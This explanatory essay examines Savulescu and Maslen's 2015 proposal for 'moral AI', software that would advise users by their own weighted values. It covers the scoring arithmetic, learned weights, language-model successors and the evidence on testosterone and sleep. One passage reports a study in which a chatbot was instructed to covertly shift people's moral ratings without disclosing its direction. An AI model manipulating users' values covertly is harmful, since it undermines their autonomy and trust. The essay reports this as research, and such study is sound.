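# Savulescu and Maslen's "Moral AI": a 2015 proposal for software that helps people act on their own values

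## What the chapter proposes and its claimed advantage over biomedical enhancement

Moral AI is proposed software that would monitor a person's condition and surroundings, warn of bias, and advise on what to do according to that person's own moral values. Two Oxford ethicists, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, named it and sketched how it might work in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015). Their text appeared in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen (2014), as one of sixteen chapters that grew out of a conference in Pilsen, in the Czech Republic, in November 2012. The electronic edition came out in August 2014, but later writers use the copyright year, 2015.

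Moral enhancement means deliberately improving a person's moral judgment, motives or conduct. Parents, schools and religions have always attempted it. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral enhancement* (2021), most of the applied-ethics literature deals with biomedical enhancement, which works through drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. Savulescu had defended biomedical enhancement for years before he and Maslen wrote about software, and the chapter compares the two approaches.

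### The case for changing people's biology

Savulescu and Maslen start from the lasting limits of human moral psychology and the harm those limits do in a globalised world. Savulescu had already developed this starting point with the philosopher Ingmar Persson. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) wrote that for most of history people lived in groups small enough for everybody to know everybody, with tools that affected only the immediate surroundings and the immediate future. They hypothesise that our moral psychology is still suited to those conditions, even though technology now allows a few states to destroy the world with nuclear weapons and may soon allow many more people to do comparable damage with engineered viruses.

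They add that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but most drivers never get the chance to save as many. So even a very few malevolent people become dangerous when they have powerful enough means.

Malevolent people are not the only source of trouble. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, describe how decent people ordinarily care more about kin and friends than about strangers, more about a particular person than about a statistical life, and more about the near future than the distant one. These leanings do little damage in a village, but they matter a great deal when the problem is climate change or poverty on another continent.

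Persson and Savulescu think moral education has worked too slowly, and they argue that people have improved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with technology. They therefore want research into biomedical means. Giubilini and Savulescu, whose later paper *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017) develops the moral AI into an artificial moral advisor, mention two candidates: serotonin to moderate aggression, and propranolol, a heart drug, to reduce racial bias. Other writers have suggested oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust and generosity.

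None of this amounts to a working treatment programme. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu admitted that the techniques were not imminent, and in 2017 they wrote that no biomedical intervention existed for many of the features that worried them. They call their proposal "cautious", meaning that biomedical enhancement is probably one indispensable means among several. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, likewise knew of no software built specifically for moral enhancement, although people could already ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT for moral advice. The chapter therefore compares two largely hypothetical technologies by what each would do to a person if it worked.

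### What the moral AI would do

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Michał Klincewicz cites page 84 of the chapter and divides the system into four parts. An environment monitor supplies morally relevant information about the user's surroundings. A prompter alerts the user to morally important situations or events. An adviser nudges the user towards what he should do. An observer tracks how the user actually behaves.

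Savulescu and Maslen's abstract matches this list only roughly. It describes an AI that could "monitor, prompt and advise", and does not mention an observer. But Klincewicz also reports that the system would adjust its record of the user's priorities to fit his conduct, which it could hardly do without observing him. Klincewicz describes the monitor too narrowly. Savulescu and Maslen want it to track the physical and environmental factors that affect decisions, so it has to monitor the user as well as his surroundings. *AI as IA* (2025) likewise describes the proposal as constant monitoring of a person's physiology, mental states and environment.

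Savulescu and Maslen's proposed system is what Klincewicz calls "weak" AI, which applies techniques from the field to make better software. Strong AI aims at human-level cognition in a computer, and a strong moral AI would presumably aim at moral agency, or at least a human capacity for moral reasoning. Savulescu and Maslen's system "gathers, computes and updates data to assist human agents with their moral decision-making", but the user makes the decision. The system has no moral standing or moral outlook of its own. This limit is important to their argument because a machine that reached its own moral conclusions would need a moral theory, and people would disagree about which one to use.

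### The argument from pluralism and autonomy

People do not agree on a single account of right action, which leads to a common objection to every kind of moral enhancement. Critics say that without an agreed account, nobody can tell which changes to a person would be improvements, so the project is doomed.

Savulescu and Maslen reply that the objection, so far as it has any force, applies to certain biomedical means and not to software fitted to each user. Propranolol shows why. The exploratory study *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* lists two effects of the drug: it can reduce implicit racial bias, and it can make people's judgments less utilitarian, meaning less inclined to approve whatever produces the most good overall. Nearly everyone would welcome less racial bias, but whether less utilitarian judgment is an improvement depends on whether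 utilitarians are right about ethics, which people dispute. The drug pushes utilitarians and their opponents in the same direction, and neither can choose to have only one of its effects. Sparrow goes further in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, arguing that calling such effects "moral enhancement" at all presupposes a contested account of what it is to act morally, and that by the same standard alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could make people more moral too.

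A tailored adviser avoids this difficulty. The user tells the software which values he holds and how much each matters to him, and it works out what they imply for his choice. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian could ask it the same question and get different answers. The designers do not have to decide between them, so the system preserves moral pluralism, here the view that there are several sound moral values and that reasonable people may rank them differently. Pluralism is a narrower claim than moral relativism, which holds that moral claims are true only relative to a person, group or culture. Klincewicz quotes Savulescu and Maslen as holding that common human morality "does require some objective standards", though how software should treat a user with bad values is a hard question for them.

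Savulescu and Maslen also claim that the moral AI would increase the user's autonomy as well as respect it. Autonomy here means governing one's conduct by values one has considered and accepts as one's own. According to Klincewicz, they think the software would increase autonomy by prompting users to reflect on their values and assent to them, and by equipping users to follow those values more successfully. Giubilini and Savulescu give an example of the second way. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but throws it in the wrong bin because he doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents end up. He lacks the information and time to meet his own standard, and software that supplied the information would give him more control over his conduct.

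Savulescu and Maslen conclude only that moral AI has "one advantage" over biomedical forms of enhancement. They do not say that it would change behaviour more or make the search for drugs unnecessary.

How much that advantage is worth depends on the drug. The case is good against an intervention that strengthens or weakens a particular moral emotion in everyone who takes it. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, gives the fullest version of this case, arguing that such interventions bypass the person's reasoning and make him a passive recipient of a change in his own character, even if he consented to it. Someone in cognitive therapy can deliberate about the changes as they happen and stop if he does not identify with them, but someone whose nervous system a doctor has altered directly has much less room to do so. Lara also cites patients who struggled to recognise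 themselves after deep brain stimulation.

But some drugs serve whatever values a person already has. A man who regrets his temper and takes a drug to improve his impulse control becomes better by his own standards, and a neighbour with quite different values could take the same drug for the same reason. Savulescu and Persson have imagined a pill that gives a selfish person a clearer view of other people and leaves him to deliberate for himself. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they go further and argue that effective biomedical enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Lara answers that drugs will not be able to tune emotions so finely any time soon. He is probably right, but his objection is to the present state of pharmacology. If drugs became precise enough, one for self-control could preserve pluralism about as well as the software does.

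### Advice does not supply the will to follow it

The most serious difficulty for moral AI comes from an argument Savulescu himself had made with Persson four years before the chapter. They were responding to the philosopher John Harris, who thought that better reasoning would achieve moral enhancement without biological intervention. Savulescu and Persson argued that to be morally good, a person must not only know what is good but also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism and fear of outsiders. They granted that education helps against racism, but denied that recognising racist beliefs as false is enough to remove every xenophobic reaction. Biomedical enhancement aims to strengthen the motivation to do good, which advice alone seems unable to do.

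Giubilini and Savulescu's account of human failings helps show the limits of advice. People process information badly, as with the cup, and make judgments that conflict with their own principles, as when a racist intuition sways a committed egalitarian. Software can help with both problems. But people also fail to act on correct judgments, through weakness of will or because of bodily states such as low blood sugar, which can make them aggressive. A moral AI could at best warn of the bodily state, and the user would still have to do something about it. Klincewicz doubts that he would, because a man with a lifelong habit of fighting may take a warning that he is getting angry as a cue to prepare for a fight.

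Lara counts resolve and self-control as part of autonomy, alongside reflection on one's values. If he is right, the moral AI strengthens the reflective part of autonomy but does much less for resolve and self-control.

Advocates of a rival design, a Socratic assistant that questions its user instead of giving recommendations, concede that their system cannot correct the motives that keep people from acting well and that, in the first instance, it can remedy only failures of thinking. They reply that people sometimes change their values after thinking about them, so a good argument may influence their motives indirectly, and that virtual reality could make the suffering of distant people vivid enough to affect someone who is unmoved by statistics. They also expect people to trust a reliable machine more than a human conversation partner.

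Experiments support part of this reply. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated immoral events from 1 to 9 and then discussed them with a chatbot for about five minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to raise low ratings and lower high ones, without telling people which way it was pushing. The changes lasted, as the title reports, so conversation can evidently shift moral judgment. But the chatbot pushed people in opposite directions depending on their initial ratings, so the result doesn't show that the better argument wins. A change in ratings also doesn't show that people would act differently.

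It is also unclear how much the arguments themselves influence people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), subjects considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some received ChatGPT's advice with an argument and others without one, and the advice influenced their judgments either way. That looks at least partly like deference, whereas the reply depends on people being persuaded by the arguments.

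The prediction about trust has held up less well. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four preregistered studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when the advice was identical. Lower trust need not mean less influence, however. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that advice from an AI and advice from a human influenced choices in nine sacrificial dilemmas to a comparable extent. The objection about motivation concerns cases where people must give up something such as money, time or a grudge, which nobody in these studies had to do.

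A designer could try to change motives directly. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that people become more motivated when something inspires them to act morally, but not when they are merely told how to act. Giubilini and Savulescu allow for personal stories, games and emotionally engaging cues, which might well help. But Lara thinks AI poses less risk to autonomy than drugs do because it does not aim to change motives directly, and an adviser designed to stir its user's feelings would lose some of that safety. Berber finds the same trade-off across the proposals for moral enhancement by AI: the more reliably a method changes behaviour, the more it tends to reduce autonomy.

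Giubilini and Savulescu decline to call their advisor "preferable" to biomedical enhancement. They say that would depend on the risks and benefits of each intervention and on whether certain conservative objections to biomedical means are sound, such as the charge that these means offend human dignity or tamper with what is valuable in human nature. But they place the burden of proof on anyone who objects to altering human biology and also rejects the advisor. The biological objection does not obviously apply to an external tool that people can choose whether to use, as they do a computer, so such a critic would have to explain what is wrong with it.

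Public opinion seems to agree. In *Artificial Moral Advisor and Moral Enhancement*, a conference presentation, Liu, Moore and Wilks (2024) described a survey of 301 adults in the United Kingdom. Respondents read short stories about people who improve in patience, courage, humility, generosity or honesty by means of an artificial moral advisor, a drug, gene therapy, a brain implant or an implant under the skin. They found the advisor more morally acceptable than the biomedical methods, and the more they thought a method altered a person's biology, the less acceptable they found it. They therefore objected to interference with the body, which is closer to the conservative objections than to Savulescu and Maslen's argument from pluralism. The stories also stipulated that the technology was safe and that it worked, so they assumed the problem of motivation was already solved. In one of them Sam,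 who would once have lashed out at a late co-worker, uses the advisor and is "easily" able to think of reasons for the delay.

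## Recording the user's values and calculating advice

Before advising a user, the moral AI asks which of a long list of values he holds (p. 88, quoted at length by Klincewicz). Savulescu and Maslen suggest nine to start with: respecting other people's autonomy, helping others, not harming others, justice or fairness, legality, protecting the environment, family and other significant relationships, fulfilling duties and promises, and maximising net utility (ensuring that overall benefits outweigh overall costs). Including family is a little surprising, given Savulescu's worries about favouring kin, but a user may give it as much weight as he likes.

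The user then gives each value a weight from 0 to 1. In the chapter's example, someone who cares very strongly about not harming others, a bit about not breaking the law and not at all about the environment enters 1, 0.5 and 0. When the user faces a decision, the software scores each option on each value, from –1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. It adjusts the scores according to the weights and uses the results to suggest the best course of action.

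The passage contains no formula. The plainest reading is that the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products:

total = sum of (weight × score)

The software would recommend the option with the highest total. The word "amplifying" doesn't fit this reading well, since multiplying a score by a number between 0 and 1 can't increase it. Still, a programmer would probably write something like this. *Machine Ethics*, a paper on the difficulties of programming ethics into robots, describes a sort of weighted average as the usual way to combine dimensions of value, and criticizes the coefficients as rather arbitrary.

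### A worked case

In an invented case, a user discovers that a colleague has been illegally dumping the firm's chemical waste in a wood. He can report the colleague or keep quiet. He has entered the chapter's sample weights, and only those three values are at stake.

| Value | Weight | Score for reporting | Score for keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | –0.4 | 0.2 |
| Legality | 0.5 | 1 | –0.5 |
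| Environmental protection | 0 | 1 | –1 |
| **Total** | | **0.1** | **–0.05** |

The colleague would probably lose his job if the user reported, so reporting scores –0.4. Keeping quiet spares him but leaves people who live near the wood at some risk, so it scores only 0.2. The total for reporting is –0.4 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.1, and for keeping quiet it is 0.2 – 0.25 – 0 = –0.05. The software therefore advises the user to report. The damage to the wood, which many people would think the main issue, doesn't affect the result because the user gave the environment a weight of 0.

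The user chose the weights but not the scores, which the software produced. Suppose it rates the colleague's prospects as worse and scores the harm of reporting at –0.6. Reporting now totals –0.1 against –0.05 for keeping quiet, so the advice flips although the user's values have not changed. Any score below –0.55 would flip it. Nobody can measure whether losing a job compromises "not harming others" by 0.4 or by 0.6, and the question is partly moral. Some people think a penalty that a wrongdoer has brought on himself shouldn't count as a harm against reporting him at all, and whoever designs the scoring has to decide whether to count it.

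In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (2022), O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer argue for this reason that no such system can be fully personalised. Its designers' values will influence the advice in ways that no user could fully reconstruct. The argument from pluralism relied on designers not having to take sides between users, but that is true only of the weights.

The designers also influence which options the software considers. If it had included a third option, persuading the colleague to clean up the wood, and scored it 0, 0.5 and 0.5, that option would have won with a total of 0.25.

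The advice also depends on the rule for combining the numbers. The software could compare the options on the user's most important value first and use the others only to break a tie. With the original scores, that rule favours keeping quiet, by 0.2 to –0.4. A user who cares "very strongly" about not harming others might well prefer this rule, but the procedure does not include asking him. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) similarly complains that rule-based moral software in general requires someone to rank the principles in advance, and that the user may not be able to see the basis for the ranking.

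The best defence of the arithmetic is that the software could show it to the user, who could then object to the –0.6, add an option or notice that a margin of 0.15 is too small to rely on. This would make the moral AI more of a worksheet than an adviser. The user would have to do much of the moral reasoning, which may be an advantage for people who want to reason better.

### Two faults in adding up

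Some of the nine values overlap. If an act benefits a stranger, the software counts the benefit twice, under helping others and under maximising net utility. A user who gives both values full weight therefore gives helping an effective weight of up to 2, on a scale that should stop at 1. The software also counts harm twice, under not harming others and under net utility. The user could correct for this by lowering one of the weights, but only if he notices the overlap, and someone who simply ticks the values he recognises probably won't.

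Adding up scores also allows smaller considerations to outweigh a grave wrong. In another invented case, a man has promised his guilty brother a false alibi that will send an innocent person to prison. He weights not harming others at 1, family at 0.6 and promises at 0.5. Giving the alibi scores –1 on the first value and 1 on each of the others, for a total of 0.1. Refusing reverses all the scores, for a total of –0.1, so the software advises him to commit perjury. Many people would say that a promise to one's brother is no reason at all for jailing an innocent person. A designer could add a veto for very low scores, but the scale makes that awkward because it stops at –1. If ruining a stranger's life already "fully compromises" the value, killing him can't score any lower, and if the designer reserves –1 for killing, most everyday harms have to score close to zero.

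Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some participants gave the patients points for favourable attributes, much as the moral AI would. But ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so that a fact about a patient mattered only past a certain level or mattered more at some levels than at others. Participants also dropped some considerations to make a hard choice manageable. Six lacked confidence in their judgments, and four changed their minds during the interview. The study was small and covered only one medical question, but it suggests that a single fixed weight per value would misrepresent many users, even if they filled in the list carefully.

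### Learning the weights from behaviour

The weights can change after the user enters them. Klincewicz reports that if the user acts in a way that puts legality above fairness, the software changes its settings to match. This is sensible because people describe themselves badly. A user who entered 0 for the environment but cycles to work and sorts his rubbish has probably entered the wrong number.

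In the dumping case, however, the feature could do harm by lowering the user's standards when he fails to meet them. With the original scores, the software advises him to report his colleague, but he keeps quiet because he dreads the row that would follow. Over the next few months he lets other breaches pass for the same reason. The software treats this as evidence that he cares less about the law than he said, and cuts the weight of legality from 0.5 to 0.2. Reporting now totals –0.2 and keeping quiet 0.1, so the next time the software advises him to keep quiet. Any weight below 0.4 would change the advice in this way.

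Overwriting a user's principles with a record of his recent conduct undermines the autonomy that the moral AI was supposed to increase. It also conflicts with another part of the chapter, where the adviser warns him that his present judgment may not fit his "more enduring moral principles". The software can't give that warning if it no longer has those principles to compare the judgment with.

People's choices are an unsteady guide to their values even when they face no temptation. Two studies showed this with participants who did not stand to lose a friend or a job by their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues gave people 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients per session, including the same six pairs twice each in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the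 time on average. They did so more often when the considerations conflicted, which is also when someone would most want advice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had found rates of around 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases in smaller groups.

In the 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues then trained software to predict each person's choices. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted a lot than for people whose answers and priorities were steady, and it tended to grow as the training data aged. Many participants also relied on fewer considerations in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An adviser ought to follow the change only in the second case, but the researchers conclude that choices alone aren't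 enough to tell the two apart. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well. For the moral AI, that would mean showing the user the mismatch between his weights and his conduct and asking him which was the mistake.

### Asking about cases, and versions that experts prepare

Users can enter weights only if they can express their values as numbers, which few people have ever tried to do. Giubilini and Savulescu describe several alternatives for their artificial moral advisor. The user could answer questions about what he considers right in various circumstances, and the advisor would store the answers and derive rules that fit them. He could also select criteria when he makes a choice, such as animal welfare or fair trade when looking for a restaurant, and the advisor would store his selection for next time. The advisor might also learn from the choices of other people with similar values.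 Or the user could choose a version prepared by experts, such as a Catholic advisor for someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principles apply in a given situation.

Most people find it easier to judge cases than to assign weights, though the kidney studies show how unstable their answers can be. Having the software learn from other people's answers looks riskier. When Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, now an old language model, on everyone's answers together, it predicted individuals' answers less well than small models that were each trained on one person's. If experts prepare a version, the user doesn't have to state his values, but he has to trust one expert's reading of a tradition whose members disagree.

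Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. In Firth's theory, this judge's reactions give moral statements their meaning. The advisor would be as consistent and dispassionate as the judge but would take its standards from the user, so its advice would always depend on the user's principles.

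The user can revise those principles when he sees what advice they produce. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a person who wants to be a utilitarian altruist and whose advisor tells him to give most of his income to charity. He might decide that he ought to give more than he does, settle on a third of his income, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all. This is a much better way to correct the record of his values than inferring new weights from his conduct, because he makes the change himself and knows why. But it works only if he treats unwelcome advice as a reason to think, and he could just as easily ignore it.

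### Values that change

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have a stable set of values to record. They find the chapter's weighted list more realistic than a single moral theory because people hold several competing values, but they think it neglects how rarely people follow one consistent system. Priorities shift gradually, or suddenly, as they did for many who watched the video of George Floyd's murder. A user could update his settings by hand, but he may not notice that his values have changed until he has acted on outdated advice. And if he raises the weight of racial equality, it is unclear what should happen to related values such as justice.

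Liu and colleagues also argue that a person is never free of bias and so can never enter his "true" values. On the account they favour, the brain combines learned reactions to kinds of action with estimates of an action's consequences, and the balance between the two varies with time, experience and the task. People therefore construct their moral preferences afresh in each situation. Liu and colleagues consider this flexibility useful and think the advisor would wrongly treat it as a defect.

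The point about bias is weaker than it seems. If bias ruled out recording one's values, it would also rule out making a resolution or writing a will, and people do both sensibly enough by choosing a calm moment and revisiting the result. The point about context is harder to answer. A person may rightly care more about legality when filling in a tax return than when hiding a refugee, and a single number can't represent that difference. Liu and colleagues thought that an advisor able to learn each user's priorities in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence. They wrote this a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the next proposal from Oxford relied on language models for much of this work.

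In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier advisors, including the one in the 2015 chapter, for treating personal morality as static. Savulescu co-wrote both works. The 2024 paper accepts that users of the older systems could change their settings, but objects that the advisor itself would not model how their values develop. This objection is hard to reconcile with Klincewicz's report that the moral AI would adjust the weights to the user's conduct. If Klincewicz is right, the 2015 system was less static than Savulescu now suggests, and its real problem was that it could not distinguish a change in the user's values from a failure to act on them.

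The 2024 paper proposes iSAGE, a language model that developers would fine-tune on material the user selects: his reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and perhaps records of his behaviour. It would report what his past choices suggest he puts first, how confident it was, and which factors it had relied on. In the paper's example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects the growing gaps between her visits and suggests scheduling video calls. It also points out that over the past year career has become more important relative to family among her apparent priorities, and leaves her to judge whether she wants this shift, a question the 2015 system would have settled by changing a weight.

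iSAGE remains hypothetical, and its proposers list several ways it could go wrong. An environmentalist who learns how far he falls short may give up on the cause, and a forecast of someone's future character could fulfil itself. There is a further difficulty in the design. A model that learns from a person's posts and purchases learns his excuses too, so everything depends on whether he examines the portrait or simply accepts it.

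### What language models have added

A simple version of the chapter's list no longer needs special software, since anyone can type nine weighted values into ChatGPT's custom instructions. The advice may not reflect those values, however. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 60 values to compare those that people and language models cited when judging 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum. The ten values that the models cited most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, whereas people's top ten made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. The models also matched human judgments worst in the cases that divided people. A user's weight for a value has no effect on the scoring if the software doesn't identify that value as relevant.

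When Russo and colleagues gave the models profiles of the values people tend to cite on each topic, agreement with human judgments improved by 64.3 per cent and the models drew on a wider range of values. So a list of values in a prompt can change a model's moral reasoning. But the profiles came from groups of forum users, and the researchers tested whether the models reproduced the spread of opinion in a crowd. They did not test whether a model could follow one person's priorities, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

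Personalised advice may not be more welcome, either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model had a summary of a long survey they had filled in, rather like the moral AI's opening questions. Another group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a control group's had neither. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, though the survey group later largely caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a machine that seems to know them too soon, but this can't fully explain the result, because on the first day the second group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers note that its instructions to personalise may account for the difference.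 The surveys covered personality, habits and life events, so it is unclear how people would respond to advice that cited their own moral weights.

The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster over the five days with the model that had a memory than with the control, although they did not report disclosing more. An adviser that learns a person's values by talking to him would collect many such details. O'Neill and colleagues point out that employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and the police would be interested in them, and the man who entered 0.5 for legality would probably not want his employer to know. Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own device, which would protect him if a provider's servers leaked data but not if an employer asked to see the record before hiring him.

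## Monitoring the user's condition and warning of bias

A user who has chosen his weights carefully can still judge badly when he has hardly slept. Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI would therefore monitor lack of sleep, time since his last meal, exhaustion, hormones and neurotransmitters, foods and drugs that impair judgment, heat, and noise (pp. 85–86). O'Neill and colleagues also mention stress and unwanted emotions. The software would alert the user when he is about to make a decision in poor condition, so that he could postpone it or address the condition.

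Klincewicz quotes two of the chapter's sample messages. When the user faces a decision about justice or fairness, the software could prompt him to make himself "gender-blind where possible" (p. 88). When he is short of sleep and has high testosterone, it could warn him that people in this state are more likely to make utilitarian decisions, so his view of its advice may not match his more enduring moral principles (pp. 88–89).

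The gender prompt depends only on the kind of decision, so a fairly simple reminder could deliver it. The warning about hormones and sleep is more demanding, because testosterone and tiredness must actually make people more utilitarian, the device must detect both, and the user must then correct his judgment in the right direction and by about the right amount.

### Testosterone

Some evidence supported the claim about testosterone when Savulescu and Maslen wrote. *Moral judgment and hormones*, a systematic review of 20 articles, includes a 2010 study in which Carney and Mason took saliva samples from 117 people. Those who approved of pushing a man to his death to save several others had more testosterone than those who disapproved. The correlation was weak, at 0.19, and could not show that testosterone caused the difference in judgment.

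In *Exogenous testosterone increases sensitivity to moral norms in moral dilemma judgements*, Brannon, Carr and colleagues (2019) tested whether testosterone affects moral judgements. In a preregistered, double-blind experiment, 100 students took 14 milligrams of testosterone through the nose and another 100 took a placebo. Both groups then responded to 24 dilemmas based on real events.

An ordinary trolley problem cannot show why someone sacrifices one person to save five. He may care about the number of lives, care little about the rule against killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. Brannon and colleagues therefore varied whether acting did more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required the act. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review of research with this method, explains that these variations make it possible to estimate the three tendencies separately.

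Contrary to the assumption behind the chapter's warning, the testosterone group was less willing than the placebo group to break a norm for the greater good (by 0.37 standard deviations) and more sensitive to moral norms (by 0.46).

By contrast, students who naturally had more testosterone before the experiment were less sensitive to norms. In UT Austin's *Testosterone has a Complicated Relationship with Moral Reasoning, Study Finds*, the researchers attribute this link to personality. People high in psychopathy, for example, tend to have more testosterone and to care less about norms, but the testosterone may not be the cause.

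The moral AI would measure the user's natural testosterone, and in this study higher natural levels did go with weaker regard for norms. A defender of the chapter could cite this result, but it comes from comparing people with one another. It suggests that a man with a high level may differ from other men all year round, not that his judgment today has strayed from his own principles. If his level rises above what is normal for him, the experiment is the better guide, and it implies that the warning would push his judgment in the wrong direction, because he would already be giving rules more weight than usual when the software told him to be suspicious of utility.

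This is one experiment, although its quality score of 79 per cent is by far the highest of the 20 articles in the review. The randomised trials averaged 38 per cent. Trials with 20 or 30 participants found either no overall effect or an effect in only some kinds of dilemma. In *testosterone and cortisol do not predict rejecting harm*, natural levels of the two hormones did not predict how 199 undergraduates answered dilemmas.

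Much larger trials of related behaviour also found little effect. Stockholm School of Economics' *Testosterone doesn’t affect men’s economic decisions, large study shows* reports that 11 milligrams of testosterone had no significant effect on any of nine main outcomes among 1,000 men, in tasks that measured traits such as generosity, fairness and risk taking. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*, another report on 1,000 men, found no significant effect on a test of whether people reason carefully or go with their intuition. Both reports make it harder to believe that a passing rise in testosterone matters much to moral judgment, though neither concerns moral dilemmas.

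### Sleep, stress and mood

The evidence on utilitarian judgment doesn't support the claim about sleep either. In *Nighttime Ethics*, Dickinson (2026) had 105 young adults make the same kinds of choices once between 3 and 5 p.m. and once between 3 and 5 a.m. Their average sleepiness on a nine-point scale was 4.0 in the afternoon and 7.4 at night. In one task, they decided whether to divert a trolley that would otherwise wipe out other participants' real earnings, at the expense of a different group. They made utilitarian choices about as often at night as in the afternoon.

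Studies of longer sleep loss did find changes other than the one the chapter describes. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), 26 adults took longer over emotionally charged dilemmas after two nights without sleep. Some also became more willing to accept solutions that went against their own moral beliefs, while others became less willing. This willingness changed less in people with high emotional intelligence.

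Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, put 30 young adults on simulated night shifts. At 3:30 a.m. on the second night, they rated how much different considerations mattered in five dilemmas. They scored about 46 for appeals to general principles of justice, compared with 51 in the daytime, and 27 for appeals to rules and social order, compared with 23. The questionnaire doesn't measure utilitarian judgment directly, but the higher score for rules gives no obvious reason to warn tired people that they are being too utilitarian.

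Tiredness may affect honesty more. In *Unethical decision making and sleep restriction*, Dickinson and Masclet (2023) found that people cheated more in two tasks after a week of short nights. But participants in *No Increased Tendencies for Money-Incentivized Cheating After 24-hr Total Sleep Deprivation* cheated no more after a whole night awake than when rested. In Dickinson's night-time experiment, more people claimed the top payoff of $5 for a die roll that nobody could check, but they did not lie more about coin flips when each false report took a dollar from another participant. A moral AI would therefore have somewhat better evidence for warning tired users about small lies with no obvious victim than for warning them about utility.

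Stress raises a further problem because researchers disagree about the direction of its effect. In one experiment covered by *Moral judgment and hormones*, stressed participants made fewer utilitarian choices than a control group. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a similar result from a study of 78 Chinese students, in which stress made participants more reluctant to act and more sensitive to norms. But experiments on everyday altruism conflict. In one, stressed participants with more cortisol, a stress hormone, made fewer altruistic choices in emotional dilemmas (a correlation of –0.56), while in another, people with more cortisol made more altruistic choices (0.35). Even a device that measured cortisol perfectly therefore couldn't determine from that measurement what to warn the user about.

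It is even harder to decide which moods the adviser should warn about. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, happy music made students less sensitive to moral norms, while sad and angry music had no significant effect. Students who had just written about something they felt guilty about were more sensitive to norms. Taken literally, this means that the adviser should warn cheerful users, and that someone who remembers wronging another person should distrust the scruples they then feel. Few people would accept the second piece of advice, since guilt may be what makes that person see the matter properly.

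The software therefore has to distinguish states that reveal the user's real values from states that distort them. Savulescu and Maslen treat the user's enduring principles as the standard, which is reasonable for hunger and noise but much less so for guilt or pity. Klincewicz adds that it may sometimes be right to give utility more weight than usual, in which case the warning would make the user's conduct worse. The user could partly address this by telling the software in advance which of his moods he trusts.

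### How often the warnings would be wrong

Some of the conditions on the list are easy to measure. Dickinson's participants wore sleep trackers on their wrists for a week, and the data were unusable for only 2 of the 107 who finished. Hormones are harder to measure. The researchers in the hormone review used laboratory tests of saliva or blood, which would be impractical before every difficult conversation.

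Even a perfect sleep tracker can detect only that the user slept too little, not whether this distorted a particular decision. Most of his decisions the next day may be the same ones he would have made after eight hours' sleep.

Suppose that a user makes 40 moral decisions a week and that his condition distorts 4 of them. The device flags 80 per cent of the distorted decisions, and it also flags 20 per cent of the sound ones by mistake:

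correct warnings = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

false warnings = 0.2 × 36 = 7.2

The user receives 10.4 warnings a week, of which only 3.2, or about 31 per cent, are correct. Most are false alarms, even though the device seems accurate, because he makes many more sound decisions than distorted ones. If the device caught every distorted decision, only 36 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of sound decisions, the figure would rise to 64 per cent. The designers should therefore reduce false alarms first, even if the device then misses a few more distorted decisions. For someone whose condition distorts only one decision a week, about 9 per cent of the original device's warnings would be correct, and he would probably switch it off.

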